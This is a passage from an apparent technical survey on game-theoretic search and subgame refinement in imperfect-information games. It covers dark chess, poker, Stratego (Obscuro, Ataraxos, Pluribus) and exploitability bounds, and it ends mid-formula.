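Suppose n is 7. Player one sees a 3 and knows that the number is 6 or 7. Player two sees a 4 and knows that it is 7 or 8. But player one has to allow for the possibility that the number is 6, in which case player two has seen a 3 and thinks it is 5 or 6. Each further step of this reasoning widens the range:

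- **Order 1:** Player one knows that the number is 6 or 7.
- **Order 2:** Player one knows that player two knows that it is from 5 to 8.
- **Order 3:** Player one knows that player two knows that player one knows that it is from 4 to 9.

The range keeps growing until it covers all 100 numbers, which form the common-knowledge set. Both players know that the number isn't 100, but this is not common knowledge.

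In two-player Texas hold'em, the players hide nothing except their private cards, so the set never contains more than about 1.6 million deals. Fog of War chess, another name for dark chess, has no such limit. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* gives an example in which both sides advance all their pawns until they block one another, then rearrange their other pieces out of sight on their own three back rows. The number of arrangements for each player is

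12 × 12 × (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / 4 ≈ 2 × 10⁹.

Each 12 is the number of squares available to one bishop, and the rest is the number of ways to place the king, queen, rooks and knights. A player knows their own arrangement, so about 2 billion positions are possible from their point of view. The common-knowledge set contains every combination of the two players' arrangements, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ positions.

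Play rarely becomes this closed, because both sides try to keep track of each other's pieces. In a sample of 1,000 games, the dark chess program Obscuro had to consider an average of 17,264 possible positions. But common knowledge is complicated even in the opening. A computer search found two positions, each after two moves by both sides, that are nine steps apart, where each step connects two positions that one of the players cannot tell apart. If the first position is on the board, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on for eight levels, that the second is not. This fails at the ninth level, so a program using the whole common-knowledge set would have to include both positions.

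### Leaving out remote possibilities

Zhang and Sandholm instead propose knowledge-limited subgame solving. In its simplest form, the program refines its play only in positions consistent with what it has observed, and assumes it would follow the blueprint everywhere else.

In the number game, player one would refine their choice for 6 and 7. The numbers 5 and 8 still matter because player two may consider them possible. But player one's strategy for 5 and 8 is fixed, so the program can compute the payoffs in advance and add them to the calculation. It can drop the other 96 numbers. The program then uses the resolving gadget or max-margin solving as usual.

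Doing this at a single information set cannot increase exploitability, because the program can always keep its blueprint. The guarantee fails when the program does it at every information set it reaches. Zhang and Sandholm prove this with a simpler game, shown here with 100 private states. Chance picks a state and reveals it only to player one. Both players choose heads or tails, and player two wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The state doesn't affect the payoffs, so player one is unexploitable as long as they play heads half the time overall.

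Suppose the blueprint plays heads 52% of the time in every state. Player two can win an average of 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 by always playing heads. Now the program finds itself in state 37 and refines its play there, assuming that it would play heads 52% of the time in the other 99 states. If it plays heads with probability x in state 37, its overall rate of heads is

(99 × 0.52 + x) / 100 = 0.5148 + x/100.

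No value of x can bring the rate down to 50%, but x = 0 comes closest. The program therefore plays tails every time in state 37, which is the best possible change to that state. If it changed nothing else, exploitability would fall from 0.04 to 2 × 0.5148 − 1 = 0.0296.

But the program would do the same calculation in any other state, so it plays tails in all 100. Player two can then win 1 every time by also playing tails. Refinement has raised exploitability from 0.04 to 1. The program could have switched to tails in up to seven states and still been less exploitable than its blueprint, but switching in an eighth would have made it more exploitable.

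A better blueprint doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 states and a blueprint that plays heads 50.2% of the time, exploitability rises from 0.004 to 1. If the blueprint played heads exactly half the time, however, changing any single state would make heads and tails unequal overall, so the program would leave every state unchanged.

The failure occurs because the blueprint makes the same mistake everywhere and each refinement corrects for all of it, much as two subgames can use the same gift. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a poker program whose blueprint folds too often could end up folding far too rarely. Solving the whole common-knowledge set would avoid this, because the program would choose its play in all 100 states together.

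### Restoring the guarantee

One remedy is to add each refinement to the blueprint permanently but use it only in later games. Suppose the first four games reach four different states. The program plays each game with the blueprint it had when that game began, then updates the state it reached. In the first three states, it switches to tails, which lowers the overall rate of heads to 51.48%, then 50.96%, then 50.44%. In the fourth, playing heads 8% of the time brings the overall rate to exactly 50%.

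A program can safely use a refinement in every game except the one that prompted it. If it used the refinement immediately, it would always be refining the state it was in, and so would always play tails. In a later game, the set of refined states no longer depends on which state comes up. Opponents can influence which blueprint the program uses next, but each blueprint is no more exploitable than the one before. However, the program has to store its solutions, and it gains nothing from a refinement unless the same situation comes up again.

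A program can also refine its play in the current game if it limits where it does so. Two of its information sets conflict if they contain positions that the opponent cannot tell apart. Zhang and Sandholm prove that refinement is safe if the program chooses a group of non-conflicting information sets in advance, along with the earlier ones that lead to them. In the example, every state conflicts with every other, so the program can refine only one. If it chooses that state at random, it plays tails 1% of the time in each state and follows the blueprint otherwise. Overall, it plays heads 0.99 × 52% = 51.48% of the time, and exploitability falls to 0.0296. In a game of perfect information, no information sets conflict, so the program can refine its play everywhere.

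Refining everywhere in a game with hidden information has a weaker guarantee. Zhang and Sandholm prove that if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, the result is an affine equilibrium, which is a weighted sum of equilibrium strategies where the weights add to 1 but some may be negative.

For example, suppose player one secretly chooses heads or tails. Player two can stay out and get 0, or guess, winning 0.40 if right and losing 0.60 if wrong. Guessing cannot be profitable if player one chooses heads between 40% and 60% of the time, so any rate in that range is an equilibrium strategy. Doubling the 60% strategy and subtracting the 40% strategy gives 80% heads, which is an affine equilibrium. Player two's only equilibrium strategy is to stay out, which still earns 0 against 80% heads. Player two could win an average of 0.20 per round by always guessing heads, but would then lose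 0.60 per round if player one switched to always choosing tails.

In general, no equilibrium strategy can exploit an affine equilibrium, so an opponent has to risk leaving equilibrium to exploit one. That risk only protects a player who would notice the deviation and respond. The theorem also requires an exact equilibrium, and the method can do very badly with an approximate one, as it did with the 52% blueprint.

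*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of knowledge-limited solving that is safe without any of these remedies. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, it looks for a refinement that does at least as well as the blueprint against every opponent strategy. This strict condition keeps the program close to its blueprint. In the example, no state could move away from 52%, because playing heads less often would help an opponent who plays tails, and playing it more often would help one who plays heads. To handle larger games, Liu and colleagues also restricted the opponent's strategy within the subgame, which preserves some of the guarantee. Both methods were orders of magnitude faster than common-knowledge solving in medium-sized poker games, and the second improved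 play in two-player Mahjong.

### Tests in small games

Zhang and Sandholm tested order-1 refinement at every information set, without any of the remedies. They gave the blueprints systematic mistakes, which should make the method more likely to overcorrect. Most blueprints had to act at random a quarter of the time, and some had to bet or fold at least a quarter of the time. Each was otherwise as hard to exploit as possible.

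The table gives exploitability with payoffs scaled to run from −1 to 1. The last column gives the order of knowledge at which the sets stop growing. Dark hex is a board game in which players don't see each other's moves.

| Game | Blueprint | After refinement | Order at which sets stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hex, 2 × 2 board | 0.0683 | 0.0625 | 13 |
| Four-card Goofspiel, prizes in random order | 0.171 | 0.077 | 4 |
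| Four-card Goofspiel, prizes in increasing order | 0.17 | 0 | 4 |
| Kuhn's poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 | 3 |
| Kuhn's poker, forced bets | 0.0035 | 0 | 3 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 | 3 |
| Leduc hold'em, forced folds | 0.0065 | 0.0057 | 3 |
| Leduc hold'em, forced bets | 0.0097 | 0.0096 | 3 |
| Liar's dice, five-sided die | 0.181 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Number game, 1 to 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0098 | 99 |

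Refinement reduced exploitability in every game except the number game, where exploitability rose more than sevenfold. When the blueprint was an exact equilibrium strategy, exploitability stayed at 0 in every game.

These results suggest that the counterexample is unusual, but they come from very small games. In most of them, the common-knowledge set is not much larger than the information set, which contains the positions a player has to consider. In Leduc hold'em, for example, an information set contains an average of 6 positions and a common-knowledge set about 15. The only game with a very long chain of knowledge was also the only one where the method failed. One case cannot establish that long chains cause failures, but it makes the other results less reassuring for dark chess.

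Kubicek and colleagues later combined knowledge-limited solving with unsafe refinement in their neural-network tests. In games too large to measure exploitability, they played the refined programs against blueprints. More computing time helped the methods that used the whole common-knowledge set but, for reasons they do not explain, seemed to hurt knowledge-limited solving.

### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm's first dark chess program used order-1 refinement and lost 9–1 to the game's top-rated player. Its successor, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations and samples a few hundred of them on each move. It then alternates between solving a small game built from these positions and searching further ahead. Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, estimates the values of the positions where the search stops.

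Obscuro also refines the program's play in positions that the program has ruled out but the opponent may not have. Knowledge-limited solving freezes play in those positions. In the number game, Obscuro would reconsider its play for 5 and 8 as well as for 6 and 7. It treats the order-2 set as if it were the common-knowledge set.

This would fix the example with 100 private states. Player two cannot tell those states apart, so they are all in the order-2 set, and Obscuro would choose its play for them together. But in other games, the positions that Obscuro drops can still affect the right strategy, and *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* acknowledges that the method has no worst-case guarantee.

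Obscuro scored 85.1% against the earlier program over 1,000 games, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. It won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated from 1450 to 2006. It then beat the top-ranked player 16–4 over two days, though that player had a night to study the first ten games. Part of its strength comes from the unfrozen method, since Obscuro scored 58.0% over 1,000 games against a version that used the older, frozen method.

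These results show that Obscuro plays better than the strongest known opponents, but they do not measure its exploitability. None of these opponents had trained specifically to beat it. The top-ranked player came closest to doing so, but had only ten games to study and ten more to apply any lessons.

A change can also improve match results while making a program more predictable. Obscuro often plays its strategy's most probable move, and it never randomizes among more than three moves. It scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version without these limits. The limits may help by filtering out moves that the search has briefly overrated. But dark chess requires some randomness, because an opponent who could predict every move would in effect be playing ordinary chess. The match could not show whether the limits made Obscuro more or less exploitable.

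A loss does not prove that a strategy has a weakness either. In one test game, Black failed to cover a queen attack and lost its king on White's third move. Defending against that attack every time would have drawbacks too, so even a perfect player may occasionally take the risk, and even a very weak opponent could then win by luck.

Safety is hard even to define for Obscuro, because safety is a comparison between complete strategies and Obscuro never has a complete strategy. Its blueprint is whatever remains of the search from its previous move.

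### Starting afresh in every match

Even a program that solves the whole game can be exploitable if it chooses different equilibria in different situations. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* illustrates this with a game called Coordinated Matching Pennies. Player one secretly chooses heads or tails. Chance then sends player two to situation A or B with equal probability, and both players see which. Player two then chooses heads or tails. Player one wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't.

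Player two is unexploitable if their probabilities of heads in A and B average one half. They could play heads in A and tails in B, the reverse, or heads half the time in both. An algorithm called PlayCache plays as player two over a series of matches:

1. In the first match, it plays heads and remembers this choice for the situation it is in.
2. If it returns to a situation it remembers, it makes the same choice.
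3. When it first reaches the other situation, it plays tails and remembers that too.

To measure PlayCache's exploitability, a researcher might query its action in each situation and record the results in a table. If the researcher queries A first, the table has heads in A and tails in B; querying B first reverses them. Both tables are unexploitable, but PlayCache always plays heads in its first match, so player one can win that match by playing heads.

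No fixed strategy describes PlayCache, because its choice in A depends on whether it reached A or B first. Each table shows what PlayCache would do after one particular history. In the first match, the opponent faces heads in A from one table and heads in B from the other.

### Soundness and consistency

Exploitability applies to a fixed strategy, so the paper introduces soundness for algorithms whose play may depend on previous matches. An algorithm is (k, ε)-sound if, over any series of at least k matches and against any opponent, its expected average result is at least as good as that of a fixed strategy from an ε-equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. The algorithm is ε-sound if this holds from the first match. For an algorithm that always follows the same strategy, soundness reduces to exploitability.

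Checking soundness directly would mean considering every possible series of matches, so the paper defines three levels of consistency based on how closely an algorithm's decisions agree with an ε-equilibrium.

| Consistency | Requirement | Guarantee with hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Each decision fits some ε-equilibrium, which may be different each time | None |
| Global | After any series of matches, a single ε-equilibrium fits every decision so far | The average result eventually comes within ε of the game's value, or exceeds it |
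| Strong global | The same ε-equilibrium fits every decision in every possible series of matches | ε-sound from the first match |

A locally consistent strategy, one that matches some equilibrium in each situation, can still be exploitable. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, one equilibrium strategy plays heads in A and tails in B, while another plays heads half the time in both. An algorithm that follows the first in A and the second in B would play heads 75% of the time overall, so player one could win an average of 0.50 per match by always playing heads.

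In chess and other perfect-information games, local consistency is enough if each decision comes from a subgame perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium remains optimal from every position, including those that good play would never reach. Each position has a single value, so an algorithm can combine optimal moves from different equilibria.

PlayCache is globally consistent, because after any series of matches its choices fit one of the two tables. Its early losses therefore become less important over time. For a globally consistent algorithm, the average loss relative to the value of the game is at most

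ε + |S| × Δ / k,

where |S| is the number of information sets in which the algorithm might have to act, Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, and k is the number of matches. For PlayCache, ε is 0, and |S| and Δ are both 2, so the limit is 4/k. The actual loss is smaller. PlayCache loses 1 in the first match and breaks even on average afterwards, for an average of 1/k. In no-limit hold'em, with its 6 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets, the limit would be meaningless for any number of matches that anyone could play.

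Strong global consistency avoids even the first loss. DeepStack and Libratus are the paper's main examples, because safe refinement makes each new solution fit the strategy the program has been following. The program never has to compute the whole strategy, but in theory all its decisions belong to it. This assumes that refinement works as the theory requires, but both programs used approximations.

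An algorithm can remember past matches and still be sound. Zhang and Sandholm propose updating the blueprint between games, which also lets one game affect the next. But their program plays each game with a complete strategy that it chose beforehand, and none of these strategies is more exploitable than the original blueprint. PlayCache instead decides which strategy to follow after seeing the situation.

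### Online Outcome Sampling

The problem affects Online Outcome Sampling as well as toy algorithms. This algorithm was described in 2015 as certain to converge to an equilibrium strategy with enough search time. It runs a version of CFR that samples random paths through the whole game, with more samples around its current situation. It then plays the strategy it has found for that situation.

Each search approaches an equilibrium, but searches from different situations may approach different ones, so the algorithm is only locally consistent. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* reports an experiment with Coordinated Matching Pennies in which the researchers ran separate searches for A and B. After a million iterations, the strategy from each search was exploitable for about 0.001. Combining the play in A from one search with the play in B from the other gave a strategy exploitable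 for 0.17. A similar experiment with Kuhn's poker also produced a combined strategy more exploitable than any of the separate ones.

The researchers deliberately started the searches near different equilibria, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in normal use. The initial bias was small, equivalent to fewer than 500 samples, and its effect on each search's exploitability faded. But nothing steered the searches towards the same equilibrium, so with more computing time each could become more accurate and still approach a different one.

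Combining the searches' answers in a table revealed this flaw, which testing each search separately would have missed. But a table hides the flaw in PlayCache. A table is reliable if the algorithm's strategy in each information set does not depend on previous matches. Kubicek and colleagues met this condition in their large games, apart from random variation in training, by restoring the blueprint after every game. They restored it because changing the neural network for one subgame also altered its play in others, and early tests suggested that keeping those changes made the program worse overall.

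## Can limiting the size of each change keep refinement safe?

The resolving gadget protects a strategy by limiting what the opponent could earn with each hand it might hold. Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to check. An alternative is to keep the refined strategy close to the blueprint. If the blueprint is hard to exploit, small changes to it should give an opponent little new to exploit.

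### One step of a learning rule

In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) treat refinement as a single step of learning. Many learning algorithms improve a strategy in rounds, adjusting it a little at every information set each time. A search is update equivalent to such an algorithm if, at every information set, it chooses actions with the same probabilities that the algorithm's next round would produce. The program computes only the decisions it faces, but they all belong to the complete strategy the algorithm would have reached by updating everywhere. If a round of learning improves the whole strategy, so does the search.

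The search works as follows:

1. The program samples hidden positions that fit its observations, according to how likely they are under the blueprint.
2. From each position, it tries every legal action and plays out the rest of the game with the blueprint for both players.
3. It averages the results to estimate the value of each action.
4. It applies the learning rule once, using the blueprint's probabilities and these values.

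With enough samples, the result approaches the exact update. The program never has to list the common-knowledge set because it samples only positions it considers possible.

The simplest learning rule always picks the action with the highest value. In chess, repeating this eventually leads to optimal play, but in rock-paper-scissors it can cycle through the three actions without settling. A gentler rule, mirror descent, multiplies the probability of each action by e^(s × q), where q is the action's value and s is the step size, then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1.

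The game with 100 private states shows why the step size matters. Player one's blueprint there chooses heads 52% of the time, and correcting the whole mistake in each state separately led to tails every time. Suppose player two's blueprint always chooses heads, so heads is worth −1 to player one and tails is worth 1. One mirror descent step in every state gives these results:

| Step size | Player one's rate of heads | Exploitability |
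|---|---|---|
| No step (blueprint) | 52% | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 51% | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.08 | 48% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.74 |

Any step smaller than 0.08 helps, and any larger step does harm.

For cooperative games, in which all players receive the same payoff, Sokota and colleagues prove that a small enough step at every decision never lowers the average score, as long as the blueprint gives every action some probability. They tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. With seven-card hands, search raised the average score from 23.66 to 24.28. Overly large steps reduced the benefit and could make play worse than the blueprint. They have no such theorem for zero-sum games, where mirror descent can also cycle instead of converging.

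### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*, reduce this cycling by adding a magnet, a reference strategy from which the learning rule penalises any departure. In each information set, magnetic mirror descent chooses the strategy π that maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − η × KL(π, ρ) − (1/s) × KL(π, π_old).

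- The first term is the average value of the player's action, if both players otherwise follow the old strategy.
- The second is the penalty for departing from the magnet ρ. A larger η means a stronger pull.
- The third is the penalty for departing from the old strategy π_old. A larger step size s means a smaller penalty.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. KL(π, ρ) is the sum of π(a) × log(π(a)/ρ(a)) over all actions, and it is zero only if the two strategies are identical. The solution is

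π_new(a) ∝ [π_old(a) × ρ(a)^(sη) × e^(s × q(a))]^(1/(1 + sη)),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add to 1. Without a magnet, η is 0 and the formula reduces to mirror descent.

Sokota and colleagues prove that repeated steps lead to an equilibrium of a modified game, in which the magnet penalty is subtracted from each player's payoff, if the steps are small enough for the strength of the magnet. For games with several decisions, the proof requires a special representation of complete strategies. The evidence for updating each information set separately, as a search does, comes from experiments.

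The modified game's equilibrium is not usually an equilibrium of the real game. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that with a fixed, uniform magnet, some exploitability remains however long the algorithm runs. A single step can therefore harm a perfect blueprint. In the matching game that pays player one double for matching tails, the equilibrium strategy is to choose heads two thirds of the time. Both choices have the same value against an equilibrium opponent, so only the magnet changes the strategy. If sη is 0.1, one step towards a uniform magnet lowers the rate of heads to 65.3%, which is exploitable for 0.014. The step is therefore not safe in the technical sense, although the harm is small.

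Sokota and colleagues tested the search in two small games with almost no shared information: dark hex on a 3 × 3 board and a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves. Their blueprint played at random. Search cut the blueprint's approximate exploitability from 74 to 50 in dark hex and from 78 to 50 in the other game, on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimated these figures by training attackers, so the true values may be higher. A random blueprint is also easy to improve. With a stronger blueprint, they measured only match results, which search tended to improve.

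### Ataraxos

Magnetic mirror descent is the basis of Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. In Stratego, players arrange their pieces in secret and try to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights. Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, with one neural network to arrange the pieces and another to choose moves and predict the result. A third network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces.

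Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. With 25 legal moves, it would sample about 40 arrangements and try every move in each. It plays each of these 1,000 games for 40 moves, using its move network for both sides, then predicts the result. It averages the predictions for each move and uses the averages to take one step of magnetic mirror descent. The move network provides the old strategy, and the magnet is the strategy of choosing a random piece and then a random legal move for it.

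Ataraxos penalizes departures from the move network with a weight of 0.02 and departures from the magnet with a weight of 0.002. Suppose two moves are equally likely under both. If their estimated values differ by 0.01, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Ataraxos plays the better one 61% of the time. If they differ by 0.1, it plays the better one 99% of the time. The step can therefore be large when the search finds a clear difference. Sokota and colleagues consider larger steps acceptable during play than in training because the estimates are more accurate and the update affects only the current decision.

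Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, in a 20-game series with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to his play, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. That makes the series a better test of exploitability than most matches, but playing only 20 games limited his chances of finding a best response. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 Stratego World Championship.

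A version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per player, allows a rough comparison of play with and without search. The networks alone beat Niemeijer, then the top-ranked player, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, the program won a second series against him with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws, although he already knew its style. Chance could account for part of the improvement.

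Matches between versions of the full Stratego program give clearer evidence that step size matters. The table shows each version's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on match results.

| Version | Elo rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search as used against Niemeijer | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Search without the magnet | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
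| Larger penalty for departing from the move network (0.05) | 2160 | 2124–2201 |
| No penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

Without the penalty for departing from the move network, the program was much weaker with search than without it. The remaining magnet penalty was so small that the program nearly always played the move with the highest estimated value. Those estimates are based on the assumption that the opponent plays like the move network, and Sokota and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to that network's peculiarities. The evidence that the magnet penalty helps is weaker because the confidence intervals overlap. These ratings do not measure exploitability.

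Because the search imitates a single update, more computing time can make its estimates more accurate but cannot take it beyond that step.

### Keeping the magnet fixed

Kubicek and colleagues remove this limit by training the strategy for as long as time allows while using the blueprint as a fixed magnet. They prove two bounds on the result, which hold if the program solves the whole game with the magnet penalty.

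Let ε be the sum of both players' exploitabilities under the blueprint and η the strength of the magnet. The first bound limits how far the players can move:

KL(r₁, m₁) + KL(r₂, m₂) ≤ ε/η,

where m₁ and m₂ are the blueprint strategies and r₁ and r₂ are the refined ones. A short argument explains why. Let u(x, y) be player one's average payoff, without penalties, when the players use strategies x and y. At the refined equilibrium, neither player would do better by returning to the blueprint, which carries no penalty:

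- For player one, u(r₁, r₂) − η × KL(r₁, m₁) ≥ u(m₁, r₂).
- For player two, u(r₁, r₂) + η × KL(r₂, m₂) ≤ u(r₁, m₂).

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the total penalty is at most u(r₁, m₂) − u(m₁, r₂). The first payoff is at most what a best responder could win against player two's blueprint, and the second is at least what player one's blueprint earns in the worst case. The difference between these two bounds is ε, so the total penalty is at most ε. The players move away from the blueprint only if the gain covers the penalty, and they can gain little by moving away from a good blueprint.

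Strategies that are close together also have similar worst-case results, which leads to the second bound:

exploitability of the refined strategies ≤ ε + R√(4ε/η).

Here R is the largest payoff in the game, ignoring its sign, and exploitability is again the sum for both players. With R = 1 and η = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, the limits are:

| Blueprint's exploitability (ε) | Limit on total movement | Limit on exploitability after refinement |
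|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.045 |

The bound is useful only for good blueprints. In a game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the players' combined exploitability cannot exceed 2, so the limit of 2.2 in the first row doesn't rule anything out. Even in the second row, refinement could make the strategies 46 times as exploitable as before. A stronger magnet lowers the limit, but it also leaves less room for improvement. The bound guarantees no harm only if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, because then the strategies cannot change at all.

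This is weaker than the gadget's guarantee, but it reduces the instability that near-ties cause in unsafe refinement. When player one's blueprint throws rock 34% of the time instead of a third, unsafe refinement turns player two's random strategy into "always paper", which is exploitable for 1. With the blueprint as a magnet of strength 0.2, player two throws rock 33.3% of the time, paper 35.0% and scissors 31.7%, which is exploitable for only 0.017.

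### Changing only a subgame

During play, the program refines only a subgame, so the second bound limits exploitability only within that subgame. Suppose player one can end a game of rock-paper-scissors in a draw before it starts, or enter and choose a throw in secret. The blueprint has player one enter 1% of the time and then always throw rock, while player two replies at random. Player two's strategy is unexploitable, and player two could gain at most 0.01 per game, by always replying with paper. So ε is 0.01, and the second bound for the whole game would be 0.46.

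But if the program refines only player two's reply, it takes as given that player one has entered. Under the blueprint, player one must then have thrown rock, so paper wins 1 every time instead of an average of 0.01. The magnet penalty is too small to offset this, and player two now throws paper 99.3% of the time. A player one who always enters and throws scissors wins an average of 0.99 per game. The blueprint's mistake was almost harmless in the whole game because it came up so rarely, but an opponent can make it come up every time by always entering.

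Kubicek and colleagues acknowledge that exploitability can exceed the bound in this way, but argue that, in practice, a strong blueprint is often also hard to exploit within each subgame. The limit on movement within a subgame still holds when the program considers only the positions it treats as possible, as in knowledge-limited solving, but the separate changes can still add up. The theory also doesn't fully match its use, because the proofs cover representations of complete strategies, while the neural networks choose probabilities separately in each information set.

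### Training during play

Kubicek and colleagues tested these ideas with Regularized Nash Dynamics, a learning method that also uses a magnet. During ordinary training, the magnet periodically moves to the latest strategy.

The first experiments used the matching game and rock-paper-scissors, with blueprints exploitable for less than 0.02. With unsafe refinement and a fixed magnet, the strategy stayed close to equilibrium. With a moving magnet, it gradually approached the best response to the blueprint's opponent, which a real opponent could exploit. Each magnet limited how far the strategy could move from it, but nothing limited the total movement. In rock-paper-scissors, weakening a fixed magnet also brought the strategy closer to this best response.

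For Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a 2 × 2 board, they refined every decision with 2, 5 or 10 seconds of training, combined the results into a complete strategy and calculated its exact exploitability. In these tests, resolving helped weak blueprints most but slightly harmed the strongest ones in Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel. More time did not remove the harm. An imitation of Ataraxos's single update also made the weakest blueprints less exploitable. When a blueprint has almost no mistakes left to correct, small errors in the estimated values, the sampled positions and the simulated games can outweigh any improvement.

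They also tested Battleship on 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 boards and Goofspiel with ten cards, where they could not calculate exploitability. The refined programs played against blueprints from separate training runs, so the refinement could not rely on the opponent's exact strategy. For fairness, the opponents received the same amount of extra time for ordinary training. In Battleship, refinement won more than 80% of games.

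Longer training during play beat the single update in all these games, and the single update brought only a small gain in Battleship. Unsafe refinement with a fixed magnet often did better than resolving, possibly because resolving learns more slowly, since it reduces each update when the gadget's opponent is likely to opt out. These are match results, so they do not show which method was least exploitable. They also do not show that longer training would improve Ataraxos, whose networks had far more training and may have left less to correct.

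Kubicek and colleagues restored the network to the blueprint after every game because training for one subgame also changed its play in others. This happens because a neural network uses the same parameters for all information sets, whereas a table stores separate probabilities for each one. Ataraxos avoids the problem because its search adjusts only the probabilities for the current move and leaves the network unchanged.

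## Does safe refinement work with more than two players?

The two-player safety proof assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss. With three or more players, one opponent can also gain from another opponent's loss, so the proof fails and it becomes unclear what "exploitable" means.

Pluribus, the best-known program for a game with more than two players, had no safety guarantee. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced the program, which beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Facebook AI, which helped develop it, says it was the first program to beat top professionals at a major benchmark game with more than two players or teams. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that Pluribus won 48 mbb/h against five professionals, and 32 mbb/h when five copies of it faced one professional.

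Pluribus refined its play during each hand. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) explains that Pluribus started from presumed beliefs about each player's cards. Where the search stopped, it assumed every player would continue with one of a few blueprint strategies. According to Li and Huang, it weighted the possible deals by how likely all the players were to reach them, as unsafe refinement does. Brown said the professionals had time to observe Pluribus and adapt to it, but the results still measure its winnings against particular people.

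### Measuring exploitability with several players

Exploitability compares a strategy's worst result with the value of the game, but a game with three players may not have a single value. Suppose players one and two each choose left or right at the same time. If they match, each wins 1 and player three, who has no decisions, loses 2. Otherwise everyone gets 0. Both choosing left is an equilibrium worth 1 to player one, and so is both choosing right. Both choosing at random is also an equilibrium, but it is worth only 0.50. Players one and two may also do badly if they follow different equilibria, since they both get 0 if one chooses left and the other chooses right.

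Li and Huang therefore measure a complete set of strategies, one for each player. A player's best-response gain is how much more that player could earn by switching to a best response while everyone else's strategy stays the same. There are two common ways to combine these gains:

- The best-response gap is the largest gain available to any one player.
- NashConv is the sum of all the players' gains.

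NashConv and the gap are both zero only in a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. The gap does not correspond to exploitability in this way, because a player's gain from changing strategy depends partly on how badly that player is doing now.

The difference matters in the earlier two-player example. Player one could win 1 by ending the game but enters a subgame instead, and refinement makes player two take a win rather than a draw in that subgame.

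| | Blueprint | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Player one's payoff | 0 | −1 |
| Player one's best-response gain | 1 | 2 |
| Player two's best-response gain | 1 | 0 |
| Best-response gap | 1 | 2 |
| NashConv | 2 | 2 |
| Player two's exploitability | 0 | 0 |

The gap doubles because it includes player one's incentive to stop entering, which grows once player two starts to profit from player one's mistake. This does not contradict the two-player theorem, which covers only player two's exploitability. A larger gap therefore does not always mean that the refined strategy is easier to beat.

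NashConv can miss such changes because one player's gain may fall as another's rises. Li and Huang tested 162 refinements in random three-player games. In 66 of them, the gap rose but NashConv did not, while NashConv never rose unless the gap did too.

### Value that passes between opponents

With three players, the gap can rise even if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium and the refinement doesn't lower the program's payoff against it. In an example from Li and Huang, player one decides whether to pay 1 to player three. At the same time, player two decides whether to reimburse player one for any payment. Player three makes no decisions.

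| Player one | Player two | Player one's payoff | Player two's payoff | Player three's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't pay | Either choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays | Reimburses | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Pays | Refuses | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the blueprint, player one doesn't pay, and player two would reimburse a payment. Nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the gap is 0. If refinement makes player one pay, player one still gets 0, but player two loses 1. Player two could avoid this loss by refusing to reimburse the payment, so the gap rises to 1.

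The problem shows up only in the margin of player three, who benefits, and not in player two's. Li and Huang calculate an opponent's margin by taking its average payoff under the blueprint and subtracting what it could earn by best responding to the refined strategy. Player two got 0 before and can still get 0 by refusing, so its margin is 0. Player three used to get 0 and now gets 1, so its margin is −1.

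The refinement also puts player one at risk of losing 1 if player two refuses, whereas the blueprint could never lose. Every payment in this game is between two players, so the game is a sum of two-player zero-sum games. Even with this simple structure, a program cannot establish safety by checking each opponent separately.

### Four sources of harm

Li and Huang proved that refining one player's strategy in a subgame can raise the gap by at most four terms:

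new gap ≤ old gap + A + ε + ΣM + Θ

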